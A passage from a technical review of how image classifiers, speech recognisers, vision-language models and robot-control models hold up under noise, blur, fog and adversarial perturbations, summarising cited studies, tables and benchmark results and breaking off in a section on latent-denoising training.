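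The formula also implies that a model can become much more robust to noise but only slightly more robust to attack. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.26. To double the distance from 0.23, the model would have to cut its error rate at the same noise level to about one in 600,000.

### From linear models to neural networks

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the formula still roughly holds. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the error nearest to the image. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The network that deviated most had been trained to resist attacks, and its errors were further away than predicted.

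They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. If the model is wrong on 1% of the noisy copies of an image, many other copies must lie just outside the region of errors. A region with a flat edge has the fewest such neighbours, so at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, which is again 0.23 in the example. To exceed this distance, a model must make fewer errors in noise.

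The theorem concerns the noisy copies, which are far from the original image, so it doesn't prove that the original has an error nearby. The argument for that claim depends on the measurements, which come from small classifiers.

Both results also apply to one image at a time, but a benchmark reports an average. An average error rate of 1% could mean that the model always fails on one image in a hundred and never on the rest. In practice, the errors were more widely spread, and a network trained and tested at noise level 0.1 failed at least once in a thousand tries on about 40% of the images.

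The argument doesn't cover blur, weather or echo because they don't move an input randomly in all directions. Defocus blur moves a photograph in a direction determined by its content, and echo adds delayed copies of the same voice. An error on a blurred photograph proves only that the nearest error is no further from the original than the blurred version is. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether robustness to attack extends to these corruptions.

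### Training against attacks, testing on corruptions

Most of the experiments use adversarial training, in which developers compute a damaging perturbation for each training image and teach the model to answer correctly despite it. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one trained adversarially and one trained on noisy images. They tested all three on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. The table gives accuracy averaged over five levels of corruption severity.

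| Corruption | Ordinary training | Trained on attacks | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training helped overall, most of all with noise and glass blur, but it made the model much worse in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe contrast reduction, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

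Later work on larger images seemed to contradict even the overall gain. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training could greatly reduce robustness on ImageNet-C, again especially in fog and at low contrast.

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) shows that the strength of adversarial training explains much of the disagreement. An ordinary classifier got 74.6% of CIFAR-10-C images right. Adversarial training with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value raised this to 82.7%. At the usual strength of 8/255, accuracy was 73.8%, because the model had also become less accurate on clean images. The model most robust to attacks is therefore unlikely to be the most robust to corruptions.

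Other results from Kireev and colleagues weaken the case for a single remedy. On larger photographs in 100 classes, adversarial training at its best strength raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. On the small images, adding noise to half of the training images gave 85.0% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for their best adversarial training. Accuracy on images corrupted by fog or contrast changes fell under every method they compared.

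### Why fog and contrast get worse

Fog and noise affect different frequencies in an image. We can describe any image as a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a sky that fades towards the horizon, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Noise is relatively strong in the high frequencies, and blur removes them. Fog and loss of contrast mostly affect the low frequencies.

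Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed that training on attacks or noise teaches a model to ignore an image's fine detail (high frequencies) and rely on its gradual changes (low frequencies). They tested this by adding patterns of one frequency at a time to images. Both kinds of training made the model much less sensitive to high frequencies and more sensitive to the lowest. With noise made up only of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary model had less than half the error rate of the models trained on attacks or noise.

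But frequency is only part of the explanation. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. This may be because fog also washes out the scene behind it, which added noise doesn't imitate.

### An average that hides the link

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained classifiers on photographs of five groups of animals and tested them on ten common changes, including noise, blur, rotation and partly hidden objects. They scored each model by dividing its accuracy on the changed images by its accuracy on clean ones. Three of the four models trained on adversarial examples averaged 0.85, the same as an ordinary model, and the fourth averaged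 0.84.

The individual scores appear to be related. For one of these models, gains on some corruptions and losses on others cancelled out. Its score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 for noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 for blur, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for contrast and from 0.94 to 0.87 for brightness.

The conclusion also depends on how many kinds of noise and blur a test includes. Laugros and colleagues kept only one of each because a model trained on one kind of noise or blur also coped with the others. The model gains about 0.03 if we average the four changes above equally, but about 0.10 if we weight them as ImageNet-C does, with three kinds of noise and four of blur.

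Their evidence for independence is much stronger in the other direction. Training on all ten common changes raised the average score on those changes from 0.85 to 0.97, but the score under a simple attack computed on the model itself stayed at 0.02.

Laugros and colleagues suggest closing the gap by counting rotations and lighting changes as attacks and training on the worst case of each. This can backfire when training data are scarce. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, found that training on worst-case masks, darkening or motion blur could leave a model less robust to those same changes than ordinary training did. They proved this for a simple linear model with fewer examples than dimensions. Such changes hide the feature that distinguishes the classes, so the model learns to rely on it less and has too few examples to find it again.

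### Noise and attacks in speech

Speech recognisers can become more resistant to noise without becoming more resistant to attack. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) compared Whisper with a SpeechBrain model trained on far less audio. With white noise as loud as the speech, the SpeechBrain model had a word error rate (WER) of 89.1%, and Whisper small had 52.0%. With adversarial perturbations that had one ten-thousandth of the energy of the speech, the rates were 63.2% and 61.5%, so Whisper's advantage almost vanished. The reversed ranking of recognisers in Speech Robust Bench is further evidence that resistance to noise doesn't predict resistance to attack.

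Both kinds of robustness increased with model size. From the smallest multilingual Whisper model to the largest, word error rate fell from 93.2% to 32.6% in noise and from 96.1% to 34.1% under attack, and the two rates stayed within ten percentage points of each other at every size. Larger models also made fewer errors on clean speech, so the parallel improvement may reflect general ability more than a shared weakness. The attack results come from only 75 recordings, but they suggest that varied training data helped only against noise, while size helped against both.

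### Attack-resistant encoders in vision-language models

Those image experiments used classifiers. Malik and colleagues studied the same question in vision-language models by giving LLaVA-1.5-7B different image encoders. They tested each version on 500 images from each of four question-answering datasets and two captioning datasets. Their strongest general attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. Higher scores are better.

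| Image encoder | Questions, clean → attacked | Captions, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.5% → 0% | 100.3 → 1.1 |
| CLIP adjusted afterwards to resist attacks (FARE) | 48.5% → 14.2% | 87.6 → 13.0 |
| Trained on attacks from the start | 51.9% → 25.9% | 96.1 → 41.6 |
| The same, with the rest of the model also trained on attacks | 49.4% → 30.2% | 92.1 → 43.5 |

The encoder trained from the start had learned from a web-scale set of attacked images paired with text. Its accuracy on questions about clean images was 2.6 percentage points lower. Accuracy at reading text in pictures fell further, from 42.9% to 39.0%, which matters more for the shopper with the price label than for someone who wants a photograph described.

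The encoder also has to be robust before the rest of the model is trained on attacks. When Malik and colleagues did this training with the ordinary CLIP encoder, accuracy on clean questions fell to 36.5% and accuracy under attack stayed at zero.

They also tested the encoders on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C and concluded that encoders trained on attacks from the start handle corruptions better than earlier attack-resistant ones. A comparison with ordinary CLIP is more useful to a developer. The table shows what share of its score each version lost between the mildest and strongest severity.

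| Corruption | Questions (VQAv2), ordinary → resistant | Captions (COCO), ordinary → resistant |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 10.4% → −0.7% | 10.7% → 3.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.2% → 14.8% | 33.9% → 31.2% |
| Glass blur | 28.0% → 23.7% | 58.9% → 51.8% |
| Motion blur | 12.9% → 19.5% | 21.6% → 47.0% |
| Fog | 7.8% → 17.8% | 14.5% → 60.8% |
| Low contrast | 13.3% → 37.0% | 31.2% → 94.9% |
| Average of all 15 | 12.7% → 13.9% | 24.3% → 35.7% |

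This is close to the pattern in small classifiers from 2019. The resistant encoder lost less performance to noise, glass blur and compression, but far more to fog and low contrast. In question answering, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, as they did for Laugros and colleagues. In captioning, the resistant encoder was clearly worse overall.

These losses are measured from the mildest corruption, so they leave out any harm already done at that severity. A model that failed at every severity would show no loss. The two encoders were also trained on different data, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a developer who adopted the adversarially trained encoder for security could end up with a model that does worse on foggy images.

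### Random noise against attacks

Robustness to noise can help against attacks indirectly. Malik and colleagues added random noise to undo damage from attacks. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the attack-resistant models and barely changed scores on clean images. The benefit remained when they computed the attack over many noisy copies, but they caution that it doesn't extend to an attacker who knows the model and adapts fully to the defence.

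Olivier and Raj tried a similar defence on Whisper base. Adding noise cut the model's word error rate under attack from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised it on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. The defence depends on the model tolerating the added noise, so training a model to handle noisy recordings can reduce the errors the defence adds on clean speech.

A flat boundary does not easily explain recoveries this large. If an attack has pushed an input across such a boundary, random noise is at least as likely to push it further past it as to bring it back, so no more than about half of the inputs should recover. Malik and colleagues found that noise moved the encoder's output for attacked images back towards its output for the clean ones, raising the average similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. This suggests that some attacks move inputs into small pockets of error, and that random noise easily moves them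 out again. The linear formula may therefore fit multimodal models less well than it fitted the small classifiers.

### What one test says about the other

Random noise fits the shared explanation best, since both a mathematical argument and consistent experiments support it. Glass blur and JPEG compression fit it in the experiments, probably because they mainly disturb fine detail. Motion blur and defocus blur gave mixed results. Results for fog and low contrast contradict the explanation, as do those for brightness changes, though less strongly. There is little evidence on echo, missing sound or upside-down pictures.

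A developer who tests for only one kind of robustness can still draw some conclusions about the other. A model that often fails in random noise is probably easy to attack, but one that does well in noise may be just as easy to attack, as Whisper was, and training on a range of common corruptions doesn't change that. A model that resists attacks will probably also cope with noise, but the developer still has to test it in fog and poor light.

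A noise test can also expose a defence that doesn't work. Ford and colleagues re-examined several published defences that others had already shown to be ineffective, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A lack of improvement is a warning sign but not proof, because one model for handwritten digits resisted small attacks even though its accuracy in Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. The resistant model had apparently learned to turn each pixel black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

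Even a good result on noisy images may not hold when the images are processed differently. A classifier trained on noisy images correctly classified 57% of heavily noisy photographs when it received them directly, but only 10% when they had first been saved as JPEG files. Developers should therefore test on images that have gone through the same steps as their users' images.

### An experiment to settle the rest

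Researchers still mostly test the two kinds of robustness separately in vision-language models. Saxena and colleagues describe research on attacks as "a distinct line of work" and leave attacks out of their benchmark. Malik and colleagues tested both kinds, but with encoders that differed in more than one way.

A better experiment would train several copies of one encoder on the same data. One copy would get ordinary training, one would train on noise, and the others would train on attacks of different strengths. Researchers would connect each copy to the same language model and measure accuracy on clean images, on every corruption and under attacks that adapt to the model's defences. They would need to compare copies with similar accuracy on clean images to avoid mistaking a generally better model for a more robust one. If accuracy on blurred images rose with resistance to attack, teams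 could group blur with noise, but if it stayed the same or fell, they would have to treat blur as a separate problem.

Another copy could train on attacks made up only of gradual changes across the image. Yin and colleagues showed that training on random noise of this kind doesn't help with fog, but a worst-case version might. If it did, the trouble with fog would come from the kind of attack developers train on, which they could change. A similar experiment could vary a speech recogniser's training in the same way and test it on echo, missing sound and noise.

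## Do laboratory corruptions predict failures in use?

Most image results so far come from pictures damaged by software, though R-Bench includes some damage from real cameras. Sceptics doubt that such tests predict how well a model will handle the photographs and recordings people actually send it.

Critics first question whether laboratory corruptions are realistic. Generated blur is usually even across a picture, unlike real defocus blur, and artificially darkened images lack the grain of real low-light photographs. The standard lists also omit some everyday faults. None of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C imitates a finger over the lens, glare from the sun or a photograph that cuts off half the label. The summary score weights every type equally, however rare it is. Most tests also apply one corruption at a time, but a hurried photograph may be blurred, tilted and badly framed at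 once.

### An early warning from image classifiers

The best-known evidence for this view is several years old. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers on artificially altered images and on unaltered photographs. The unaltered sets included ImageNetV2, a newer collection modelled on ImageNet's original test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in a variety of scenes.

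A classifier that is more accurate on the original photographs usually does better on new ones too. Taori and colleagues therefore subtracted the accuracy they would expect from the original score:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the original photographs and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new ones. The function β gives the accuracy that ordinary models with the same original score tend to reach on the new photographs. Effective robustness, ρ, is acc₂ minus this expected accuracy. If models that score 80% on the original set usually score 68% on the new one, a model that scores 80% on the original set and 71% on the new one has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

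Classifiers with high effective robustness to generated corruptions often had little or none on ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. For effective robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

But ImageNetV2 contains new pictures of the same kinds of object, not blurred or noisy photographs. The weak correlation is good evidence that robustness to generated blur doesn't help a classifier with unfamiliar photographs, but it doesn't show whether generated blur predicts failures on photographs that really are blurred. Some generated changes, including blur and altered brightness, also predicted the natural shifts better than others did.

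Taori and colleagues found that only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Today's vision-language models learn from far more varied images than most of those classifiers did, so the figure of 0.24 may not apply to them.

### Photographs that users took

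A more direct test is to give vision-language models the flawed photographs that people take. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) did this in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, using 1,859 pictures of household products from VizWiz, a collection of photographs by blind people. They checked whether four models named the product, brand and variety. They kept only photographs that most reviewers felt able to describe, so a person could usually still tell what was in them.

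The best model, GPT-4.1, was correct on 98% of the photographs without flaws, 75% of those with flaws, and 69% of those with several flaws. The main flaws were blur, bad framing and rotation.

That 23-point loss is far larger than the average losses of 1.7 to 3.5 points in VLM-RobustBench. In the earlier expected-loss example, it would mean 115,000 extra errors a day instead of 40,500. Part of the difference comes from selection. Garg and colleagues counted a photograph as flawed only if at least four of five reviewers flagged the same kind of fault, whereas the VLM-RobustBench averages include many harmless changes. Naming the exact variety of a soup also requires reading small print, which many multiple-choice questions do not.

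The faults may not explain the whole loss either, because the flawed and faultless photographs show different products. Garg and colleagues found that rounded labels on cans and nutrition facts panels also made errors more likely. When they used a regression to separate these effects, all four models were still sensitive to image quality.

Laboratory results seem to predict failures in use better if we look at the most harmful changes instead of the average. In VLM-RobustBench, the most harmful change was enlargement, which may have cropped the pictures much as bad framing does. A team that had looked at its worst results would have had some warning that badly framed pictures could cause failures.

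VizWiz also shows how often faults occur, which corruption benchmarks do not. Garg and colleagues started from 14,398 photographs that contained text and most reviewers could describe. At least four of five reviewers agreed on a fault in 5,432 of them, or 38%. Only 2,599, or 18%, were nearly free of faults. Sighted people presumably take fewer flawed photographs, so these shares apply only to blind users.

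How well a benchmark predicts failures in use also depends on its mix of tasks. *From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) covers 42,617 conversations in which people uploaded images to Microsoft Copilot in 2024. Reading text appeared about 15 times as often as judging positions. Xing and colleagues found that blur always hurt models on a text-reading test, so a benchmark that gives the two tasks equal weight will probably understate the harm from blur. Ye and colleagues worked from short written summaries to protect privacy, so they could not count how many images were blurred or dark.

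### Why real recordings are hard to interpret

Recent speech benchmarks also use recordings from ordinary life. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 recognisers on about 17 hours of online videos and recorded conversations. The ten best had word error rates (WERs) of 2.6% to 4.0% on clips with background music, but 12.5% to 19.5% on clips with noise such as chatter or traffic. Their WERs were also 3.3 to 5.1 percentage points higher on joyful or excited speech than on angry or fearful speech, a difference that tests of noise and echo alone would not have predicted.

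When Ginjala and colleagues added noise as loud as the speech, the WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, one of the ten models, rose only to 7.4%. On the real noisy clips it was at least 12.5%, even though the speech was in the foreground. Noise may account for only part of this difference, because the speakers in the generated test were reading prompts aloud and nobody has a noise-free version of the online clips. The results therefore don't establish that generated noise is too easy.

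*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. The team collected 690 hours of mostly spontaneous speech from YouTube, much of it in languages that other tests neglect. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 22.3% on the Indonesian recordings, compared with 5.9% on FLEURS, a widely used set of sentences read aloud. The YouTube speakers interrupt each other, use different words and sit at different distances from the microphone, and the comparison can't show how much each of these contributes to the gap.

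The two benchmarks give conflicting results on accent. Ayllon and colleagues found that second-language varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and Filipino English, were the hardest group for many recognisers. In the tests by Tu and colleagues, 14 of 15 recognisers made fewer errors on Indian English than on the other five accents. The lowest WER was 7.0% for Indian English and 23.7% for Scottish English, a native accent. The recordings probably differ in topic, sound quality and pace as well as accent.

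The strongest reason to keep testing with artificial corruptions is that they isolate the cause of a failure. When a program adds echo to a clean recording, the speaker and the words stay the same, so the echo must have caused any consistent rise in errors. A developer deciding whether to fix the microphone or the model needs to separate causes in this way. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which describes the Bench-C test, acknowledges that natural or mixed corruptions may be closer to some uses. Bench-C applies one corruption at a time because mixed corruptions can entangle several visual factors.

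Real darkness may affect a model differently from generated darkness. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines how many layers, or successive steps of processing, a language model goes through before it stops depending on the numbers that represent the image. In five models, that point came 2.25 to 2.57 layers earlier for 543 real low-light photographs than the researchers had predicted from their other experiments. But the photographs had no well-lit versions, so the researchers used a different method for them, which could also explain the shift.

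Testers can get some of the benefits of both approaches by capturing the same material twice. *DocPTBench* (2025) pairs digital documents with photographs of the same pages. Translation scores were 12% lower for the photographs. The words are identical, so the drop must come from the photography, but each photograph may combine poor light, a bad angle and blur, which makes the specific cause hard to identify.

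Another option is to record the conditions in which each photograph was taken. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) tests 17 models on documents and relates their errors to lighting, image quality, capture method and whether the page was on a screen. Models with similar overall accuracy often failed under different conditions, so a firm that photographs receipts in dim restaurants could choose an unsuitable model if it looked only at the overall score.

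### Tests that models have learned

Scores on a public benchmark can also overstate robustness when models have learned the benchmark's peculiarities. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 11 open speech recognisers. Its main test used VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches whose official transcripts contain many mistakes. For example, the transcripts often leave out an opening "thank you" that is audible in the recording.

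A recogniser that relies on the sound should write the words missing from a transcript, even though they will be counted as errors. The six models with the lowest word error rates (WERs) on VoxPopuli, 5.4% to 5.8%, repeated 18% to 30% of the transcripts' mistakes. The other models, with WERs of 6.5% or above, repeated 10% or less. About 3% of the words in the official transcripts are affected, so repeating 30% of the mistakes lowers a model's WER by about 0.9 percentage points without any improvement in speech recognition. Learned mistakes could therefore account for a good part of the gap between the two groups.

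Many of the models repeated fewer mistakes when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences, but a copy of the original speaker's voice brought the mistakes back. Five models almost stopped repeating the mistakes when eight seconds of unrelated conversation were added to the end of a real clip. These models could evidently recognise the words but produced different ones when the recording sounded like VoxPopuli.

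In another test, Lebryk and colleagues silenced a spoken number and checked whether the models wrote it anyway. The top models did so in up to about 40% of cases on public recordings and only slightly less often on newly collected ones. This makes the test weaker evidence of learning, since the rest of the sentence may help a model guess the number.

Some models kept repeating mistakes in the official transcripts even when noise or echo was added to the public recordings, so their scores on a corrupted version of the benchmark would overstate how accurately they transcribe speech. In other models, noise stopped this behaviour. Their scores would drop because they lost this unearned advantage as well as some real accuracy, so the test would exaggerate the harm that noise does. Lebryk and colleagues mention Speech Robust Bench among the benchmarks that could be affected, because it adds corruptions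 to existing public recordings.

It is unclear how the models learned these habits. In the version of VoxPopuli that many developers download, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the models repeated mistakes about as often for speakers who appear only in the test data. The researchers recommend testing on private recordings, or at least on recordings newer than the model. An operator could test on a sample of its own users' requests, if the users consent.

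### Voice agents in a noisy café

Even realistic tests of recognition errors don't measure how often a whole system fails. Suppose an airline's voice agent needs four details from a caller. If it hears each one correctly 95% of the time, it gets all four right 81.5% of the time (0.95⁴). If noise lowers the accuracy per detail to 90%, it gets all four right 65.6% of the time. The five-point drop per detail lowers accuracy per call by about 16 points, unless the agent notices the mistake and asks again.

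*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) measured losses of this kind in 12 voice agents. Simulated callers rang to rebook a flight, get help with a computer, or make similar requests. A task counted as complete only if the agent left the company's database in exactly the right state. The researchers repeated 90 of the 213 scenarios with a French accent, with coffee-shop noise, and with both.

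Seven of the agents were chains, in which a speech recogniser passes a transcript to a language model and a third program reads the reply aloud. Three were speech-to-speech models, which take in and produce sound directly. The remaining two were hybrids. The table shows the average change in completed tasks.

| Condition | Seven chained agents | Three speech-to-speech agents |
|---|---|---|
| French accent | −10 points | no significant loss |
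| Coffee-shop noise | −10 | −4 |
| Both | −19 | less than 5 lost |

Both groups completed about half of the tasks on clean audio, so a higher starting score does not explain the chains' larger losses. A chain's language model receives only the transcript, so if the recogniser writes the wrong confirmation code, the model cannot detect the error from the text. Across the seven chains, the share of names, codes and dates that the recogniser got right had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks completed.

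The comparison included only three speech-to-speech agents, two of them from OpenAI, so it doesn't establish that the design itself is more robust. Noise also made these agents worse at judging when to speak, and the share of their calls that met the researchers' standard for a good conversation fell by 16 points.

The chained agents lost 10 points with accented speech, 10 with noise and 19 with both. Sceptics criticise testing one corruption at a time, but here separate tests would have predicted the combined loss almost exactly. Other combinations may not add up this way. Bogavelli and colleagues traced the consequences of laboratory corruptions, but they used simulated callers with synthetic voices rather than real customers. They had to rerun 12% of the trials they checked because the simulated caller had made a mistake.

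### Robots with dirty lenses

Robot-control models offer a rare chance to compare generated and physical corruptions on the same tasks. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models in simulation with the ImageNet-C corruptions and a few related ones. This table averages the success rates over four groups of tasks.

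| Model | Clean images | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69.8% | 29.6% | 10.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.6% | 86.0% | 58.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 87.2% | 62.7% |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.2% | 76.9% | 40.3% |
| StableVLA | 96.7% | 89.1% | 67.4% |

VLA-Adapter is the model that fell from 96% to about 40%. Fu and colleagues made StableVLA from it by replacing the part that connects the image encoder to the language model. The four models that began above 95% each lost the most on the group of long tasks, where an early mistake can make all the later steps fail.

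Fu and colleagues then ran three of the models on a real robot with four tasks, such as pouring water and packing a doll into a box. They digitally added noise or blur to the camera images, and in separate trials they put oil or a plastic cover on the lens. The table shows averages across the four tasks.

| Model | Success with clean images | Generated noise | Generated blur | Oil on the lens | Plastic cover |
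|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82.5% | −61.7 points | −25.8 | −20.0 | −30.0 |
| VLA-Adapter | 57.5% | −49.9 | −34.2 | −22.5 | −37.5 |
| StableVLA | 60.0% | −26.7 | −13.4 | −10.0 | −12.5 |

Generated blur predicted the physical damage fairly well. For each model, the loss from blur fell between the losses from oil and from the plastic cover, or just above both. Noise did much more harm than either, so an average of noise and blur would have overstated the harm from a dirty lens. StableVLA lost least under both kinds of generated damage, as it did under the physical damage.

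With the plastic cover on, however, π0.5 still succeeded in 52.5% of trials, compared with 47.5% for StableVLA, because its success rate without the cover was higher. Each figure comes from only 40 trials, too few to establish a difference between the two models.

### Recorded failures in service

Failures in use would be the best evidence, but public records rarely establish their causes. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software could detect poor visibility and respond properly. It followed four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The reports establish the conditions at the time, but they don't prove that poor visibility caused the crashes. Drivers are supposed to supervise the software, and they may also have failed to react.

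The Tesla case is only indirect evidence about multimodal generative models, because the software mainly turns camera images into steering and braking and doesn't answer questions or transcribe speech. The case does support the complaint about standard corruption lists, since ImageNet-C includes fog but not glare or dust.

Medical transcription is closer to the subject, because Whisper takes in sound and generates text. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a tool built on Whisper by the company Nabla. Koenecke and colleagues found invented sentences in transcripts of research recordings, so their results don't show how often Whisper invents text in clinics. According to the Associated Press, Nabla's tool deleted the original audio, so nobody could later compare a suspicious note with what the patient had said.

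Users of vision-language models have reported errors too. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI tools to describe images. One participant's tool had identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic. Another participant's tool had given the wrong name for a packet of medicine. The participants thought that framing and blur harmed descriptions most, but the survey didn't include the photographs, so clear pictures could have produced the same mistakes.

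Such reports probably miss many errors. More than half of the participants said they rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person, and a confident description of the wrong tin gives them no reason to check.

When someone reports an error, an operator can keep the original photograph or recording, with the user's permission, and ask for a clearer version. Staff could then run both through the same model. If the model also fails on the clear version, better cameras or noise reduction won't help. If it succeeds, staff could add the original fault to a clean input at several strengths to see whether a laboratory test can reproduce the failure.

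## What reduces the damage

A team whose model fails on blurred photographs or noisy recordings can switch to a better model, train the one it has differently, repair the inputs, or have the system ask for a clearer one. Most studies of these remedies report accuracy on damaged inputs. That figure can rise because damage now does less harm, or because the model has become more accurate on everything. The two parts add up to the whole gain:

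$$A'_{\text{damaged}} - A_{\text{damaged}} = \big(A'_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{clean}}\big) + \big(D - D'\big)$$

A and A′ are accuracy before and after the remedy, and D and D′ are the accuracy drops before and after it. Suppose a remedy raises accuracy from 80% to 84% on clean images and from 70% to 75% on blurred ones. Four of the five points gained on blurred images come from higher clean accuracy, and one comes from the drop shrinking from 10 points to 9. Users benefit from all five points, but only the one from the smaller drop is evidence of greater robustness.

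### Bigger models and longer reasoning

A larger model usually makes fewer errors on damaged inputs, but it may lose just as many points of accuracy to the damage. Larger speech recognisers tended to be more robust in Speech Robust Bench, whereas size made little difference to the robustness of the vision-language models in VLM-RobustBench. On MMMU-Pro, the largest Qwen3-VL model that Saxena and colleagues tested lost up to 14.5 points, about twice the smallest model's maximum loss. At its worst, it was still no less accurate than the smallest model at its worst (26.2% against 24.1%), because it had started 9.2 points higher.

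More training data made only a minor difference to those speech recognisers. Taori and colleagues found that it also brought only small gains when they tested image classifiers on new photographs.

Developers have also trained models to reason at length before they answer. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, compared six such models with the ordinary models they came from, using clean images and images with corruptions such as noise and blur. The table shows three of the six.

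| Model | Six general tests, clean → corrupted | Drop | Two mathematics tests, clean → corrupted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.0% → 60.7% | 12.3 points | 46.6% → 40.2% | 6.4 points |
| R1-OneVision (reasoning) | 70.3% → 56.3% | 14.0 | 46.8% → 40.0% | 6.8 |
| Vision-R1 (reasoning) | 73.7% → 60.8% | 12.9 | 59.5% → 51.8% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.9% → 63.9% | 11.0 | 70.4% → 64.7% | 5.7 |
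| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking (reasoning) | 79.9% → 66.1% | 13.8 | 71.4% → 65.2% | 6.2 |

The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B was more accurate than the ordinary version on corrupted images, but only because it was more accurate on clean ones. VLM-RobustBench shows the same pattern for this pair. A model with more right answers can lose more of them, so Sun and colleagues also compared each pair on only the questions that both models had answered correctly on clean images. On those questions, corruption still made the thinking version lose 2.7 percentage points more than the ordinary one. Across all six pairs, the reasoning models lost an average of 1.9 points more, though two of them did very slightly better than their ordinary versions.

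Both models in a pair also tended to fail on the same questions. Of the questions that at least one of them got wrong after corruption, about two thirds were missed by both. Training a model to reason apparently does little to change its perception.

Long reasoning may even make a model rely less on the image. In a test reported in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), researchers swapped the image partway through a model's reasoning. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8% after the swap when it kept none of its earlier reasoning, but 34.1% when it kept all of it. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) suggests a similar effect and proposes showing the model the image again at intervals.

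In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to return to the image at the right moments. To find these moments, they measured how strongly each word of the reasoning drew on the image and looked for sudden rises. Blocking the model's access to the image at those points lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 at random points. When the final answer is right, their training gives more credit to the steps that lead up to such a return. The resulting models kept their lead over conventionally trained ones under noise, JPEG compression and missing patches. The training doesn't make the model slower to answer.

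Reasoning models also had more trouble with clutter than ordinary models. Sun and colleagues added true but irrelevant details to 506 images without changing the right answers. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points for the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B and by 4.0 points for the thinking version. All five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL also lost more accuracy than the original. A sharp photograph taken in a busy shop could therefore still mislead a reasoning model.

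### Training with damage inside the model

Developers can train a model on damaged images, but it may learn to handle only the kinds of damage they chose. For example, the classifier that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images became much worse at classifying low-contrast images. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) instead left the training images clean and damaged the numbers that the encoder produced from them (*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*).

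They add random noise to about 10% of the patches and blank out another 2%. If z is the list of numbers for a patch, the noisy version is

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\tau)\,z + \tau\,\epsilon$$

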